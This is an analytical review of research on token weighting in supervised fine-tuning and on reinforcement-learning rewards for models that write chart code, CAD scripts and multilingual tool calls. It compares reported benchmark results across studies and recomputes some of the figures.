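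Much of the remaining benefit may come from avoiding damage to skills the model already has. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already program well. Its average on four coding tests fell from 51.8 to 43.9 after SFT and to 42.2 after DFT. Their method, PriFT, computes the weights once, before fine-tuning, from the original model. The simplest version, which uses the original model's p as the weight, raised the average to 55.3. On HumanEval+, a stricter form of HumanEval, none of the fine-tuned models matched the original.

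PriFT is meant to stop a feedback loop in DFT. A token that starts out likely gets a large weight, which makes it more likely and increases its weight again. Wang and colleagues sorted tokens from held-out answers by their initial probability. During DFT, probabilities in the top groups rose to nearly 1, while those in the bottom groups fell towards zero. This is worrying if the bottom groups contain product codes, because the model would become less likely to produce them.

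Li and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that all these methods are limited because a positive weight can shrink or enlarge a token's update but can't reverse it. Their alternative, SCALE, first trains a small set of added parameters with ordinary SFT and freezes them. It then trains simple controls that weaken, strengthen or reverse the effect of those parameters for each token and module. It trains these controls only to make the model's predictions more certain.

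SCALE beat DFT by an average of 1.9 to 6.1 points in maths with three models. However, Li and colleagues' analysis of a two-option case shows that extra certainty helps only if the model already prefers the right answer. If it prefers a wrong hole diameter, SCALE would make it more confident in the mistake.

### Does the right weight depend on what the model knows?

The conflict may come from differences in how well the models' earlier training covered the subject. If it covered the subject well, an unlikely reference token is more often just unusual wording. If it didn't, the token is more often something the model needs to learn. Lowering the weight of unlikely tokens should then help in the first case and hurt in the second.

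The comparisons of SFT and DFT support this only in part.

| Model and test | Before | SFT | DFT | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five maths tests | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five maths tests, sampled | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500, most probable token | 3.2 | 24.0 | 15.5 | Sabbaghi and colleagues |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 | Wu and colleagues |
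| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, competition maths in a new reasoning format | 43.7 | 52.4 | 38.1 | Sabbaghi and colleagues |

The factual questions fit the explanation best. SFT taught the model new answers, while DFT left it slightly worse than before. Wu and colleagues attribute this to DFT reinforcing what the model already predicted. The last row also fits, because its training data put special markers around the reasoning, which the model rarely produced by itself. The model learned this format with SFT but not with DFT or InfoSFT, which gave the markers too little weight. InfoSFT still raised the score from 43.7 to 47.5.

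The two Llama rows are harder to explain. The model scored almost nothing on maths before training, so SFT should have won both times, but DFT won when the answers were sampled. The two experiments used different learning rates as well as different ways of picking tokens. The low score before training may also have reflected an unfamiliar answer format more than weak maths ability. A model's score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to which weights it needs, and its probabilities for the reference tokens may be a better one.

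Wang and colleagues tested this more directly on medical questions with LLaMA-2, an older model chosen because it was less likely to have seen the material. The model averaged 31.4% on three sets of questions before training and 33.4% after SFT. They then trained on only half of the tokens, selected by the current model's probabilities. Training on the less likely half gave 33.8%, while training on the more likely half gave only 27.3%, worse than no training. This is what the explanation predicts for a subject the model hasn't learned well.

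But when they took the probabilities from the original model instead, training on the less likely half gave 35.7%, and weighting every token by p gave 35.8%. These rules favour opposite kinds of tokens, yet both beat plain SFT by more than two points. The model's prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation if opposite weights work equally well on the same questions. The differences are small, though, and the experiment used only 10,000 training examples.

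For tool use, Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,000 examples from the ToolAlpaca dataset, with several learning rates and training lengths. Plain SFT learned the new task best but lost more of the model's earlier abilities in coding, maths and following instructions. InfoSFT balanced learning the task and keeping those abilities better. They suggest that the examples' specialised format was far from what the model normally writes, which would explain why SFT's strong pull on unlikely tokens helped. They report only overall accuracy on the task, so it isn't clear whether plain SFT did better on the format or on the arguments.

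### Values that the model cannot guess

When the prompt states a value, a capable model can copy it and will likely give it a high probability from the start, so none of these weightings should make much difference. They can matter more for an internal product code that the prompt doesn't mention, because the model can learn the code only from the training examples and may give it a probability of 0.001 at first.

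A simplified calculation roughly estimates how much the weights could delay this learning. It assumes that the correct token has only one competing token, that training adjusts their logits directly in small steps, and that every method uses the same learning rate. The table shows how many steps each method takes, relative to plain SFT, to raise the correct token's probability to 0.5.

| Weighting | Starting from 0.05 | Starting from 0.001 |
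|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 1 | 1 |
| InfoSFT | 1.5 | 15 |
| DFT | 6 | 130 |
| PriFT, weighted by the original p | 20 | 1,000 |

PriFT is slowest here because its weight stays at 0.001 even after the model has begun to learn the code. Wang and colleagues recognise the problem and offer a second version for specialised subjects. It keeps a token if the original model gave at least half of its total probability to tokens no more likely than that one. This version keeps a token with probability 0.05 if it is one of 20 equally likely options, but still drops it if the model gave 0.95 to another token, as happens when a company's code differs from a well-known public one.

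In a real model, tokens share parameters, so learning one code may help with others and shorten the delays. The order of the methods is still a reason for caution for anyone who adopts DFT for its maths results and then trains on private part numbers. Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiment with the new reasoning format suggests a compromise. One round of SFT followed by one of InfoSFT gave the best results on AIME, a hard maths competition, though two rounds of SFT did better on an easier competition. A developer could likewise use plain SFT until the private codes are no longer unlikely before switching.

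Weights set by role avoid this problem because they don't depend on the probabilities the model assigns. A product code with a weight of 2 keeps that weight whether its probability is 0.001 or 0.9. But when a token's probability is 0.001, plain SFT's gradient on its logit is already close to the maximum, and extra weight can't make up for missing examples, as with the rare `hatch` option.

To test whether extra weight helps, a developer could train the same model three times on the same tool calls or CAD programs, with weights of 1, 2 and 5 on the values and on the token that ends each one. Rescaling the weights to average 1 would keep the size of the loss roughly comparable across runs. Some test prompts should state the value and others should not. The developer should count correct values separately for each group and check how many outputs still parse or run.

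## Do rewards improve programs that draw charts and solid shapes?

Reinforcement learning has improved both kinds of program, but the evidence that it corrects values is much better for solid shapes than for charts. For charts, much of the reported gain may come from more programs running without errors, and the usual scores barely measure whether the data values are right. For CAD programs, rewards have made the finished shapes more accurate even where the share of programs that run hardly changed.

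### The Meituan experiment

Ma and colleagues wanted to test rewards on a model that more SFT would no longer improve. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write plotting code for tables from scientific papers and kept the scripts that ran, which gave them about 3 million pairs of charts and code. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision model, on sets of 200,000 to 2.8 million pairs. Scores on ChartMimic rose steeply up to 400,000 pairs and more slowly up to 1.6 million. Going from 2 million to 2.8 million made no difference.

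For reinforcement learning, they started with another 130,000 pairs and filtered them twice. The first filter kept the 45,000 whose scripts stored their data in simple lists or dictionaries, so that a program could extract the values for scoring. GPT-4.1 mini then rejected charts with faults such as overlapping text or cut-off labels, which left 33,000.

The model wrote eight scripts for each chart, and GRPO compared their scores. To compute the text reward, a program rewrote each script in a standard form, so that different ways of defining the same data would not affect the score. It then compared the script with the reference field by field. Data values, with their 5% tolerance, made up 40% of this reward. Chart type and layout had to match exactly, while titles and labels earned partial credit for similar spelling.

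The first stage used 22,000 charts and the reward

R = text + 0.5 · execution

where execution is 1 if the script runs and 0 if it doesn't. The second stage gave equal weight to the text reward, the execution reward and a visual reward. For the visual reward, a vision model with 72 billion parameters compared the two charts and gave up to 100 points, of which 20 were for data. A script that drew nothing got a visual reward of 0.

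| Training after SFT | Programs that run | Low-level score | High-level score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 73.0 | 77.6 | – |
| Text reward | 97.0% | 78.1 | 82.7 | 240 |
| Visual reward | 97.4% | 79.1 | 84.0 | 1,344 |
| Text reward, then text and visual | 97.5% | 79.5 | 83.8 | 912 |

With every reward, the model scored well above the level where SFT had stalled. Ma and colleagues used a smaller version of the setup in the last row, with only 5,500 charts in the second stage, for their final model, MSRL (Multimodal Structured Reinforcement Learning). It scored 78.6 and 83.8.

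Reinforcement learning could not replace SFT, though. Training the original model with the text reward raised the share of working programs from 73.2% to 93.8%, about the same level as SFT, but the low-level score reached only 65.6 and the high-level score only 62.3.

### Did the chart values improve?

The experiment was meant to show that a reward aimed at data values fixes what SFT neglects, but neither of its scores can confirm this. ChartMimic's low-level score has no component for data values. The high-level score includes data only as one of six aspects that GPT-4o judges by looking at the two charts. Under the judging instructions that Ma and colleagues print, which follow ChartMimic's, GPT-4o checks whether the data trends look similar and whether the number of data groups matches, so a bar of height 42 instead of 47 could easily pass.

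They do say that MSRL's data values are more precise, but they support this with example charts rather than a count of correct values. Counting would have taken little extra work, because the text reward already checks every data value against the reference. Running that check on held-out charts before and after reinforcement learning would show directly whether the values improved.

The comparison between rewards doesn't support the original argument either. The visual reward gives data half as much weight as the text reward, and it did slightly better on both scores. But an appendix reports 77.8 and 81.9 for what looks like the same visual reward, which is slightly worse than the text reward. If the setup was the same, results vary between runs by as much as the two rewards differ, so the fairest reading is a tie. The high-level score also favours the visual reward somewhat, since both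 use a vision model to judge the same six aspects.

Part of the gain probably comes from more programs running. If a failed program scores zero, the SFT model's low-level score of 73.0 means that the 93.2% of its programs that ran average 73.0 / 0.932 = 78.3. With the same average and 97.0% of programs running, the score would be 78.3 × 0.970 = 76.0. On this assumption, 3 of the 5 points gained with the text reward come from more programs running and 2 from better charts.

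The assumption that failures score zero is plausible but not certain. The results table in the MSRL paper corrects the score of a rival model, ChartCoder, for whether its code passes, which suggests that failures count against a model. But the same paper gives the larger Qwen2-VL-72B a layout score of 80.5 when only 73.3% of its programs ran. That would be impossible if every failure scored zero, so some of the older results must follow a different rule. If failures were left out of the average, the whole 5 points would be an improvement in quality.

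*CharTide*, by Zheng and colleagues, uses a reward based on questions about the finished chart. They also retested several of these models and averaged over the full test set. The table applies the same calculation to their results and to those of Ma and colleagues. ReachQA is a second test, with 500 plotting scripts.

| Model, before and after reinforcement learning | Programs that run | Low-level score, all programs | Low-level score, running programs | High-level score, running programs |
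|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSRL with text reward only, original test | 93.2% → 97.0% | 73.0 → 78.1 | 78.4 → 80.5 | 83.3 → 85.2 |
| MSRL, ReachQA | 92.2% → 98.2% | 78.6 → 86.1 | 85.2 → 87.7 | 86.8 → 91.5 |
| MSRL, tested by Zheng and colleagues | 92.6% → 94.3% | 71.2 → 76.1 | 76.9 → 80.7 | 89.4 → 92.7 |
| CharTide | 94.3% → 96.7% | 79.3 → 81.7 | 84.1 → 84.5 | 91.6 → 94.7 |
| ChartMaster, with CharTide's reward added | 93.5% → 96.0% | 77.1 → 79.2 | 82.5 → 82.5 | 89.1 → 88.1 |

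The increase in the share of programs that run accounts for about two thirds of MSRL's low-level gain on ReachQA but only about a quarter in Zheng and colleagues' test. For CharTide, it accounts for most of the low-level gain and less than half of the high-level gain. The last two columns may understate the improvement, because programs that run only after reinforcement learning are probably for harder charts and so lower the average for running programs.

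ChartMaster, which Tan and colleagues released in 2025, had already been trained with reinforcement learning before Zheng and colleagues trained it further with their own reward. They describe its original reward as a set of rules that match attributes such as colours and legends. Such rules can miss faults that are obvious to a person. The rule-based reward in *MM-ReCoder* (2026), for example, can give full marks to a chart with overlapping text. ChartMaster scores slightly higher than MSRL on the low-level measure (77.1 against 76.1) and lower on the high-level one (83.3 against 87.4). Zheng and colleagues did not test a version of ChartMaster without its original reward, so their results don't show how much that reward contributed. Further training with their own reward made more programs run but did not improve the average quality of those that ran.

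Their tests also show that MSRL's gains did not extend to every kind of chart. On Plot2Code, which has 132 figures from the galleries of the plotting library Matplotlib, the share of working programs fell from 77.3% after SFT to 62.9% after reinforcement learning, a loss of 19 programs, and the overall rating fell from 3.71 to 3.24 out of 10. CharTide's share rose slightly on the same test, from 88.6% to 89.4%, so rewards don't always cause such a drop.

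### Was it the reward or the extra training?

During reinforcement learning, MSRL trained on new charts from a carefully filtered set and on hundreds of thousands of its own scripts. Ma and colleagues did not try ordinary SFT on the same charts, or SFT with extra weight on the data values. Without those two comparisons, the experiment can't show that equal weighting caused the plateau.

They also ran reinforcement learning on an older, synthetic dataset instead of their own filtered charts, and the scores still rose to 76.5 and 81.2. So the filtering explains some of the gain, but probably not most of it.

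They also tried Direct Preference Optimization, using GPT-4.1 to make the worse output in each pair by changing two or three attributes of a correct script. These pairs differ in the details that SFT supposedly neglects, yet the scores rose only to 74.0 and 78.9, compared with 78.6 and 83.8 for GRPO. This suggests that contrasting right and wrong details isn't enough, and that much of GRPO's gain comes from training on the model's own scripts or rewarding code that runs. But Fodeh and colleagues criticised Direct Preference Optimization for devoting much of its update to text that both outputs share, so the test may have emphasised the details less than it seems to.

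The plateau may come from the data more than from SFT. In Zheng and colleagues' test, CharTide scored 79.3 and 86.4 after SFT alone, on a mixture of charts, captions and code. MSRL scored 76.1 and 87.4 after SFT and reinforcement learning. Both models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With every token weighted equally, a more varied dataset therefore improved the low-level score slightly more than rewards did.

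Data values seem to remain a weak point after SFT. *ChartCoder* (2025) presents a model fine-tuned on 160,000 charts and compares it with GPT-4o on the six aspects of the high-level score. The largest gap is in data, which the paper attributes to a lack of training in reading charts. A reward could help with chart reading, but only where the image contains the answer. *What You See Is What You Get* (2026) notes that plotting scripts may contain raw data that nobody could recover from the finished chart. Ma and colleagues reduced this problem for pie charts by having the scripts print the actual values on each slice.

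Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ChartEditor*, designed a reward that is more sensitive to values. It runs the generated script and compares the drawn objects with those in the reference chart. A matching algorithm pairs the bars or points to maximize their total similarity, and missing or surplus objects lower the score. Bars are compared by their overlap. If a bar has height 42 where the reference has 47, and the two are otherwise identical, the overlap is 42/47, or 0.89, so the reward falls gradually with the size of the error. Chen and colleagues developed the reward for editing charts and report that it also improved chart reproduction.

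### Why did SFT make charts worse in one study?

SFT raised the share of working programs from 73% to 93% in the Meituan experiment. In *Chart Specification* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026), SFT lowered the share from 69.2% to 55.7% with the same 7-billion-parameter model. The share also fell in three other models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

The amount of data probably explains most of the conflict. He and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,000 to 4,000 charts, and Ma and colleagues on up to 2.8 million. With 1,000 charts the share of working programs dropped to 46.5%, and with 4,000 it recovered to 67.8%, almost where it had started. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, 400,000 pairs were enough to raise the share well above its starting point. These results fit a single pattern in which a small dataset disrupts what the model had already learned, and a much larger one improves on it. A lower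 learning rate might also have reduced the initial drop.

This pattern doesn't look much like the result of too little training signal on values. If equal weighting teaches boilerplate well and values badly, the programs should run but contain wrong details. After SFT on 3,000 charts, far fewer programs ran, while the low-level score barely moved, from 52.1 to 50.6. The programs that still ran may even have become more faithful. Wrong values could still explain some of the failures, since they can crash a plotting script, for example when two lists have different lengths.

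He and colleagues had much better results with rewards. They convert both the reference script and the generated one into a "chart specification", a structured summary of what the chart contains. A language model extracts some of the fields from the code, and the rest come from inspecting the plotted objects after the script has run. The reward then works in stages:

1. An output without the required reasoning before the code loses 2 points.
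2. Code that runs earns 0.5 points, and code that fails loses 1.
3. The chart type, the number of panels and their arrangement must all match the reference. If any of them is wrong, the script earns nothing for the semantic details that follow.
4. The remaining details earn up to 1 point each. They include the coordinate system, the axis ranges, the series labels and the data values or formula. Some chart types have checks of their own, such as the quartiles in a box plot.

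They removed parts of this reward to see what each contributed. All the versions below trained on about 3,000 charts.

| Reward | ChartMimic, programs that run | ChartMimic, low-level score | Plot2Code, programs that run | Plot2Code, text match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.2% | 52.1 | 73.5% | 47.1 |
| Format and execution only | 97.3% | 61.2 | 96.2% | 36.8 |
| Semantic details added | 81.2% | 67.0 | 84.1% | 37.1 |
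| All details, without the gate in step 3 | 86.7% | 73.6 | 84.8% | 43.3 |
| Full reward | 90.2% | 78.4 | 86.4% | 50.3 |

A model rewarded only for code that runs learned to write code that almost always runs but often draws the wrong chart. With the full reward, fewer programs ran, but the low-level score was 17 points higher, so the improvement can't have come from more programs running. This is the best evidence from charts that the content of a reward matters.

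This result still isn't evidence about data values in particular. The low-level score again excludes them, and He and colleagues did not test the reward without its data component. The score also measures some of the same things as the reward, including layout and chart type.

The claim that rewards need far less data than SFT depends on what counts as data. The reward-trained model used about 3,000 reference charts, but with 16 attempts per chart and three passes, it also trained on roughly 144,000 of its own scripts. SFT used only the references. The reasoning that the model writes before its code contributed little to the difference in results. Without this reasoning, 88.5% of programs ran and the low-level score was 77.3.

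The gains were largest on unusual charts. The score on violin plots, which show the shape of a distribution, fell from 20.0 to 15.2 with SFT and rose to 69.1 with the full reward. The training set deliberately included difficult chart types, so the charts each model saw don't fully explain the gap.

### A distance reward for solid parts

CAD allows a more direct test, because numbers determine the finished shape and a program can measure that shape. *CAD-Coder* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn written descriptions into CadQuery scripts. Training began with SFT on 8,000 scripts that matched their target shapes especially closely, continued with 1,500 examples that included written reasoning, and finished with GRPO on 150,000 descriptions and their target shapes.

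Their main reward measures how far the surface of the generated part is from the surface of the target:

1. The model writes eight scripts for a description.
2. The software runs each script. A script that fails gets a geometric reward of 0.
3. It spreads points evenly over the surface of the generated part, P, and of the target, Q.
4. For every point in P it finds the nearest point in Q and squares the distance between them. It averages these squares, does the same from Q to P and adds the two averages.
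5. It turns this sum, known as the Chamfer distance, into a reward. A distance below 0.00001 earns 1 and a distance above 0.5 earns 0. In between, the reward falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.01.

As a formula, the distance is

CD(P, Q) = (1/|P|) Σₓ min_y ‖x − y‖² + (1/|Q|) Σ_y minₓ ‖x − y‖²

where x runs over the points in P, y over the points in Q, and |P| and |Q| are the numbers of points. A second reward checks that the output contains both reasoning and a block of code. When Guan and colleagues trained on distance alone, the model began to write invalid code after about 200 steps, and training broke down.

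Without the examples of reasoning, GRPO cut the mean distance from 74.6 to 17.3 (in thousandths). The share of invalid programs only fell from 5.3% to 5.0%, so an increase in working programs can't account for the improvement. With the reasoning examples, the mean distance fell further, to 6.5, and the share of invalid programs fell to 1.5%.

The median distance fell much less than the mean, from 0.33 to 0.20 thousandths without the reasoning examples and to 0.17 with them. A few badly wrong shapes can dominate the mean, so the reward seems mainly to have prevented large errors, such as a component in the wrong place.

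This result is unsurprising given the reward's formula. Between its two limits, the reward for a distance d is about 1 − 1.98d, so a distance of 0.00033 gives a reward of 0.9993 and a distance of 0.00017 gives 0.9997. If one of the eight scripts fails and the other seven are this close to the target, the standard form of GRPO gives all seven nearly the same advantage, about 0.38, with differences of around 0.001. The model learns to avoid the failure but learns almost nothing about which of the seven good scripts is best. When all eight are close to the target, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences between them, along with any noise from the choice of surface points.

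The bearing block from the start shows how insensitive the measure is to a wrong hole size. If the block is scaled so that its longest side is 1, drilling the hole at 21 mm instead of 22 produces a Chamfer distance of about 0.000004, assuming an unlimited number of points, which is within the limit for full reward. With 8,000 random points on each surface, even two identical blocks would be about 0.00015 apart, because the points don't coincide. This is close to the median that Guan and colleagues report, so their typical part may already be as accurate as the measure can detect, whether or not its holes are the right size. They warn that sparse points on thin walls and internal cavities may let the model exploit the reward.

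The comparison with SFT is also uneven. The 8,000 scripts for SFT were the ones that reproduced their targets best, while the descriptions for GRPO included parts that had been hard to reproduce. Some of the fall in gross errors may therefore come from practice on a wider range of shapes. When Guan and colleagues ran SFT on 70,000 less accurate scripts before GRPO, the final mean distance was higher, at 9.9. They don't give a result for SFT alone on the larger dataset.

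### Do other rewards improve CAD geometry?

Niu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intent to Execution*, used overlap instead of distance. Their model, CAD-RL, works from a description and a reference image, and its reward is

R = execution × (a · overlap + b · GPT-4o's score)

where a and b are fixed weights. The multiplication acts as a gate, so a program that doesn't run gets nothing at all. GPT-4o judges whether the code does what the description asked for, and deducts heavily for measuring from the wrong reference frame or assigning a dimension to the wrong feature. These two errors had done particular damage after SFT.

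*ReCAD* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) changed the code as well as the reward. Most CAD datasets store a part as a list of coordinates. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite such lists as parameterised code, with named dimensions, loops and formulas, and kept the versions that produced a very similar image. For example, a plain list needs twelve coordinates to place six holes evenly around a circle, while parameterised code needs the number of holes, the radius of the circle and a formula. This leaves fewer numbers to get wrong, and those that remain are more likely to be ones the user would mention.

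ReCAD's geometric reward is the lower of two scores, the generated part's overlap with the target and the similarity between images of the two parts, so a good image score can't make up for poor overlap. The paper gives this reward a weight of 0.1 and correct formatting a weight of 0.9, which is probably a mistake. When none of the model's attempts at a prompt scores above 0.8, ReCAD treats the prompt as hard and shows the model the reference code while it generates more attempts. With those weights, correct formatting alone would put an attempt above 0.8, so almost no prompt would count as hard.

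The table shows validity and geometry separately. Distances are in thousandths and comparable only within a row, because the studies scale their parts differently. The ReCAD row leaves out the training with reference code, so it is closer to the effect of rewards alone.

| Study | Programs that run | Mean distance | Median distance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, without reasoning examples | 94.7% → 95.1% | 74.6 → 17.3 | 0.33 → 0.20 | – |
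| Niu and colleagues, everyday descriptions | 94.7% → 99.6% | 63.4 → 33.7 | 1.36 → 0.68 | 63.9% → 72.3% |
| Niu and colleagues, technical descriptions | 94.8% → 98.8% | 44.7 → 15.2 | 1.21 → 0.63 | 64.5% → 78.7% |
| Li and colleagues | 96.8% → 99.1% | 155.7 → 87.3 | 84.8 → 42.9 | – |

In all four rows, geometry improved by more than the increase in working programs could explain. Even if failed programs counted as zero overlap, the extra working programs in Niu and colleagues' study would account for only about 3.4 of the 8.4 points gained with everyday descriptions, and 2.7 of the 14.2 gained with technical ones. The median distance roughly halved in the last three rows, so typical parts improved too.

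CAD-RL also combines rewards with unequal token weights, two remedies that are usually discussed separately. During reinforcement learning, Niu and colleagues gave more weight to tokens that specify dimensions or otherwise affect the geometry, on the familiar grounds that a mistake in a dimension does far more damage than most other mistakes. But they never trained with the rewards and without the extra weight, so we can't tell from their result whether the weight helped.

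The SFT experiments are more informative. For everyday descriptions, adding written reasoning to the training examples raised the overlap from 49.5% to 60.8% without any reward. Reinforcement learning later raised the overlap by less, but it reduced the mean distance far more. If dilution by other tokens were the main problem, adding reasoning should have made the shapes worse, because it almost certainly made the dimensions in the code a smaller share of the training tokens. Presumably the model benefits from working out a dimension before writing it into the code.

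Like the Meituan experiment, ReCAD found that rewards work best after SFT. Reinforcement learning alone gave a mean distance of 179.5, compared with 155.7 for SFT alone. Showing the model reference code on hard prompts reduced the final distance from 87.3 to 72.5, so some of the benefit came from correct examples even in the reward stage.

ReCAD's accuracy also has a limit that rewards cannot remove, because Li and colleagues round every continuous parameter to one of 256 levels. If those levels span 100 mm, neighbouring values are about 0.4 mm apart, which is far too coarse for a bearing seat.

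### Learning from shapes without code

*Ortho2CAD* separates working code from accurate shapes most clearly, because it reports both how often programs run and how much their shapes overlap the target, counting every failed program as zero overlap. It trained an 8-billion-parameter vision model in two stages. The first stage, SFT, used about 147,000 engineering drawings from the DeepCAD dataset, paired with CadQuery code. The second, reinforcement learning, used 6,900 drawings from the Fusion 360 dataset, which has target solids but no matching code. The only reward was the overlap with the target.

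The model then faced four sets of 100 test parts. The last column shows GPT-5.5 with no training for the task.

| Test parts | Programs that run, SFT → RL | Overlap, SFT → RL | Overlap, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCAD | 100% → 100% | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.78 |
| ZeroToCAD, more complex operations | 95% → 100% | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Fusion 360 | 96% → 100% | 0.37 → 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Fusion 360, dimensions added by hand | 87% → 100% | 0.19 → 0.30 | 0.68 |

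On the Fusion 360 parts, making every program run would have raised the overlap only from 0.37 to about 0.39 if the quality of the running programs had stayed the same. The rest of the gain came from more accurate shapes. The model also improved on ZeroToCAD, whose parts were not in its training data. On DeepCAD, where SFT had already worked well, rewards from the other dataset made no real difference.

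These results show that rewards can teach a model about shapes that have no reference code, which ordinary SFT can't do. When code is available, rewards aren't necessarily better. SFT on ZeroToCAD's own code reached an overlap of 0.62 on the ZeroToCAD parts, ahead of the 0.52 that reinforcement learning achieved from a different dataset.

They also provide little information about exact dimensions. *Ortho2CAD* scales and aligns both solids before comparing them, so a part with the right proportions but the wrong overall size can still score perfectly. Most of its drawings give only the outer length, width and height. The model has to estimate the diameter of a hole by comparing it with those dimensions, much as it would estimate the height of an unlabelled bar in a chart.

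The drawings with dimensions added by hand remove that difficulty. They show the same 100 Fusion 360 parts but label individual features, so a model that reads the labels has less to estimate. Yet the reward-trained model's overlap fell from 0.56 to 0.30, even though every program still ran. The paper suggests that the unfamiliar drawing style caused the drop and that models may mistake dimension lines for edges of the part. GPT-5.5's overlap fell less, from 0.74 to 0.68.

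## Do rewards improve tool calls and data extraction?

Rewards have improved both tool calls and data extraction, but on tool calls ordinary SFT has usually done at least as well when the test data resemble the training data. In data extraction, rewards have improved the format of the records much more than the extracted values.

Tool calls are a good test of the claim about equal weighting because models now make most of their mistakes in the argument values. *Agent Seer* (2026), which presents a system for generating tool-use scenarios from tool specifications, sorts 360 records with faulty arguments by their worst fault. The worst fault was an inaccurate value in 223 records, the format in 35 and an argument's name in 11.

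### Right tool, wrong language

Chauhan and colleagues at Amazon tested SFT and rewards on errors like the one in the Spanish food order, where the model picks the right tool but writes its arguments in English.

They translated the Berkeley Function Calling dataset, a collection of user requests with human-annotated calls, from English into several other languages. Each turn in the dataset consists of one user message and the calls it requires. Of about 5,000 turns, they kept only the 832 in which the translation changed an argument value or the untrained model used the wrong language. They mainly trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and they used only Spanish training data.

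They divided the turns into training and test sets in two ways. In the first split, 17% of the test turns call a function that also appears in training, and in the second only 6% do. They describe the first as a test of learnability and the second as a test of generalisation, but in both, most test turns call a function that is not in the training set. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of about 235 and 370 turns, so one percentage point on the first split is only two or three turns.

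Five nested measures show where a call goes wrong. A turn can pass a measure only if it has passed all the earlier ones. The untrained model had these scores on the first split:

1. It calls a tool when the turn requires one: 99.6%.
2. It also chooses the right tool: 91.5%.
3. It also includes every required argument name: 91.5%.
4. It also writes every text value in the right language: 52.3%.
5. The whole call also matches the reference, allowing for different wordings with the same meaning: 32.3%.

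So in 59% of the turns, the model got the tool and the argument names right but at least one value wrong. Critics of equal weighting worry most about this kind of error.

Chauhan and colleagues designed three rewards, which they call RM-1, RM-2 and RM-3. The table gives the score for each kind of call.

| Result | RM-1, pass or fail | RM-2, by steps | RM-3, by argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call where one is needed | −1 | −1 | −1 |
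| Wrong tool | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Missing argument name | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every text value in the wrong language | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Some text values in the wrong language | 0 | 1.5 | between 1 and 2.5 |
| Right language, but a wrong value | −1 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 |
| Fully correct | 2 | 2 | 2 to 2.5 |

For RM-3, another language model scores each text value at 2.5 for the right language, 2 for the right language with slightly different wording, or 1 for the wrong language. The reward is the average of these scores. In one of the paper's examples, four currency names should be in English. An output with three of them in Spanish gets (2.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 1.375, and an output with only one in Spanish gets 2.125. RM-1 gives both outputs 0 and RM-2 gives both 1.5, so neither reward distinguishes the better output from the worse one.

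### SFT overtakes GRPO with longer training

Chauhan and colleagues compared SFT and GRPO after training both for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the data. They also compared each method's best checkpoint, the saved version of the model that did best on separate validation turns. The table regroups their results for the first split so that each row adds up to 100%.

| Training | Wrong tool, argument names or language | Right language, wrong value | Fully correct |
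|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 20.0% | 32.3% |
| SFT, fixed epochs | 36.2% | 23.4% | 40.4% |
| GRPO, fixed epochs | 25.5% | 23.0% | 51.5% |
| SFT then GRPO, fixed epochs | 24.7% | 21.3% | 54.0% |
| SFT, best checkpoint | 20.9% | 11.7% | 67.4% |
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 26.0% | 18.7% | 55.3% |
| SFT then GRPO, best checkpoint | 20.7% | 18.0% | 61.3% |

GRPO scored 11 points higher than SFT after a fixed number of epochs, but SFT scored 12 points higher when each method was evaluated at its best checkpoint. Choosing the best checkpoint raised SFT's score by 27 points and GRPO's by only 4, so the fixed schedule probably stopped SFT too early.

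The SFT loss in this study gave every token the same weight, yet training with it more than doubled the share of fully correct calls, mostly for functions the model had not seen in training. This is strong evidence against the idea that equal weighting leaves values poorly learned. If equal weighting hindered the learning of values at all, it seems to have only delayed it.

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that SFT works well here because the model already understands the request and only has to learn which language to write in. The dataset's conventions may also contribute, because their translation rules keep some values in English, such as fixed options and places in a "City, State" format. References show where these exceptions apply, whereas a reward only indicates whether an output the model tried was better or worse.

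The middle column of the table shows that SFT, at its best checkpoint, cut the share of calls with the right language but a wrong value from 20.0% to 11.7%. GRPO barely changed that share because these runs used RM-3, whose judge is told to ignore whether a value is correct. A call that orders the wrong dish in Spanish can therefore score as well as one that orders the right dish. This makes the study a good test of rewards for using the right language, but not of rewards for correct values.

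An appendix obscures this pattern by attributing 47% of GRPO's remaining failures to the wrong language, when its formula counts the failures in which the language was right. Recalculating from the fixed-epoch scores shows that wrong values had become the most common failure: 47% of GRPO's failures involved a wrong value in the right language, 36% the wrong language, and 17% the wrong tool.

### Finer rewards and heavier tokens

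With GRPO, more detailed rewards raised the share of fully correct calls at the best checkpoint from 43.3% with RM-1 to 51.0% with RM-2 and 55.3% with RM-3. Chauhan and colleagues conclude that the model needs separate feedback on each argument.

Besides being coarse, RM-1 can penalize a partial correction. As its formula is written, a call in the wrong language gets 0, but a call in the right language with a wrong value gets −1. Correcting only the language of a call with both errors therefore lowers its score. This may explain some of RM-1's poor result. Comparing RM-2 with RM-3 is cleaner, but RM-3's gain of 4.3 points amounts to only about ten test turns.

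They also tried multiplying the reward by 3 on the tokens of argument values, a reinforcement learning counterpart to the extra weight some developers give tool calls in SFT. With GRPO, the share of calls in the right language rose from 74.0% to 77.7%, while the share of fully correct calls rose from 55.3% to 55.9%, a gain of about one turn. This makes sense because the reward scores only language, and the extra weight strengthens whatever the reward measures.

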